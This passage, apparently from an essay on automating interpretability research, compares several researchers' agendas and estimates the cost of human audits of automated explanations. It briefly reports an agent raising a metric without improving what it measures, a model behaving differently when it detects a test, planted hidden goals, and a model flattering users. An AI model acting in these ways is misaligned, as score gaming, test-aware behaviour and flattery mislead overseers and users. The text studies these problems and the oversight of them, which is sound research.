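Researchers who disagree about these premises also disagree about what the agents should work on. Gao wants agents or people to reverse-engineer models completely. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which shows programmers everything a program is doing, instead of printing a few values and guessing. Complete understanding should also carry over better to future AI systems, which may be very different from today's. Gao plans to design good measures of interpretability and then steadily improve the scores, first on a model the size of GPT-1 and then on larger ones.

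AI agents are well suited to raising a score, so this programme could benefit a great deal from automation. It is also very vulnerable to the problem that Chanin's SAE experiment raised, that an agent may improve the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Gao expects researchers to keep finding flaws in their measures and replacing them. Even a perfect score might not amount to understanding. One commenter objects that AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world, and "a human can't contain all of it".

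Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which resemble a future problem but can be studied today. One example is finding a goal that other researchers planted in a model. According to Barez and colleagues, supporters of this approach accept any method that works, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. On that view, agents should try everything, and the finding in *AuditBench* that varied prompts beat most internal tools is useful.

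The weak point is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so success on the proxy may not carry over to the real problem. Nanda's view seems not to have changed since. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that his response to Cammarata's essay was lukewarm.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wants explanations that people outside AI research can use. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), imagines a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis and asks for the reason. The system replies that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the condition is common at that age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the usual pattern doesn't hold, and says so. An agent then:

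1. turns the correction into a hypothesis about what went wrong inside the model,
2. finds the units responsible,
3. compares several ways of changing them and predicts the side effects,
4. makes a permanent change, and
5. checks that the error is gone and that the model can still diagnose iron deficiency in other patients.

Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps the expert notice a mistake. This is a much better standard than whether the expert finds it convincing, because a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer would fail. But the plan assumes that the expert is right, and one of Barez's examples shows the danger. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model gave too little weight to jet lag, which Barez presents as the more likely cause. But jet lag doesn't make people breathless,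 and a long flight raises the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal. If a doctor accepted that explanation, the agent would train the model to treat such cases as less serious. A permanent change should therefore need a second opinion and a test on cases with known outcomes. Barez presents all this as an agenda, not a finished system.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford (2025) defends the field against several common objections, without promising that it will soon make models safe. Some sceptics think the best models must be too complex to understand. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This comparison is a reason to expect progress but not complete understanding, because biology has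 produced many useful treatments without a full account of even one human cell. Other sceptics say that engineers need results more than theories. Potts answers that structural engineers do need models of the wind, and gives cases in which studying networks led to better networks. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a better image classifier.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step relied on analysing the model's circuits or neurons. To judge the risk of releasing a model in the near term, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the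 long term, because attackers will eventually get past behavioural tests.

At least one practical use has appeared since then. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. The researchers used steering to suppress this awareness and see how the model behaved without it. They did this without explaining how the awareness works, so the case supports Nanda's programme more than Gao's. Potts's criticism of Cammarata's essay in October 2026 fits this record of defending the field while asking for results.

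### What would be left for people

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose that AI systems extract candidate features and circuits, rank them, write explanations and run routine checks. People would choose what to study, adjust the ranking, audit a sample, investigate failures and decide what to do about the findings.

Those who want to keep people involved argue that one automated explainer can repeat the same mistake across millions of units, whereas a human team makes varied mistakes. The explainer's reports may also look so thorough that readers stop checking them. If companies use the results to improve the models that write the next explanations, an error could reinforce itself while the explanations' scores keep rising.

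The survey suggests that for the audit, experts review perhaps 5 percent of explanations without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged or approved. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 23,000 explanations. If checking an explanation takes as long as Transluce's expert spent writing one, 3.6 minutes, the audit would take about 1,400 hours. For the model with 48 million neurons, it would take about 144,000 hours, or 72 years of one person's work.

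People do not need to check a fixed percentage of explanations to estimate how many are wrong. Checking a random sample of 1,000 takes 60 hours and gives the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whatever the size of the model. People could spend the rest of their time on explanations that a safety decision depends on, where one mistake matters more than the overall error rate.

People would also have to design the checks. An agent can test thousands of near-misses, but someone has to decide what counts as one job for a neuron, which errors are serious, and which data to withhold from the agent. AI systems could help with these choices and may come to make many of them well. But if the same system designs the checks and does the work being checked, a mistake about what people need could affect both and go undetected.

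Someone also has to judge whether an explanation is worth having. Nobody will read 48 million descriptions, so people would mostly ask an AI system to search them and summarise what it finds. That could be very useful, but people would be relying on one model's account of another.

To test whether such an account meets Barez's standard, researchers could give doctors a set of diagnoses, some of them wrong, and give only half of the doctors the explanations. If the explanations help, the doctors who receive them should catch more of the errors without rejecting more of the correct diagnoses.
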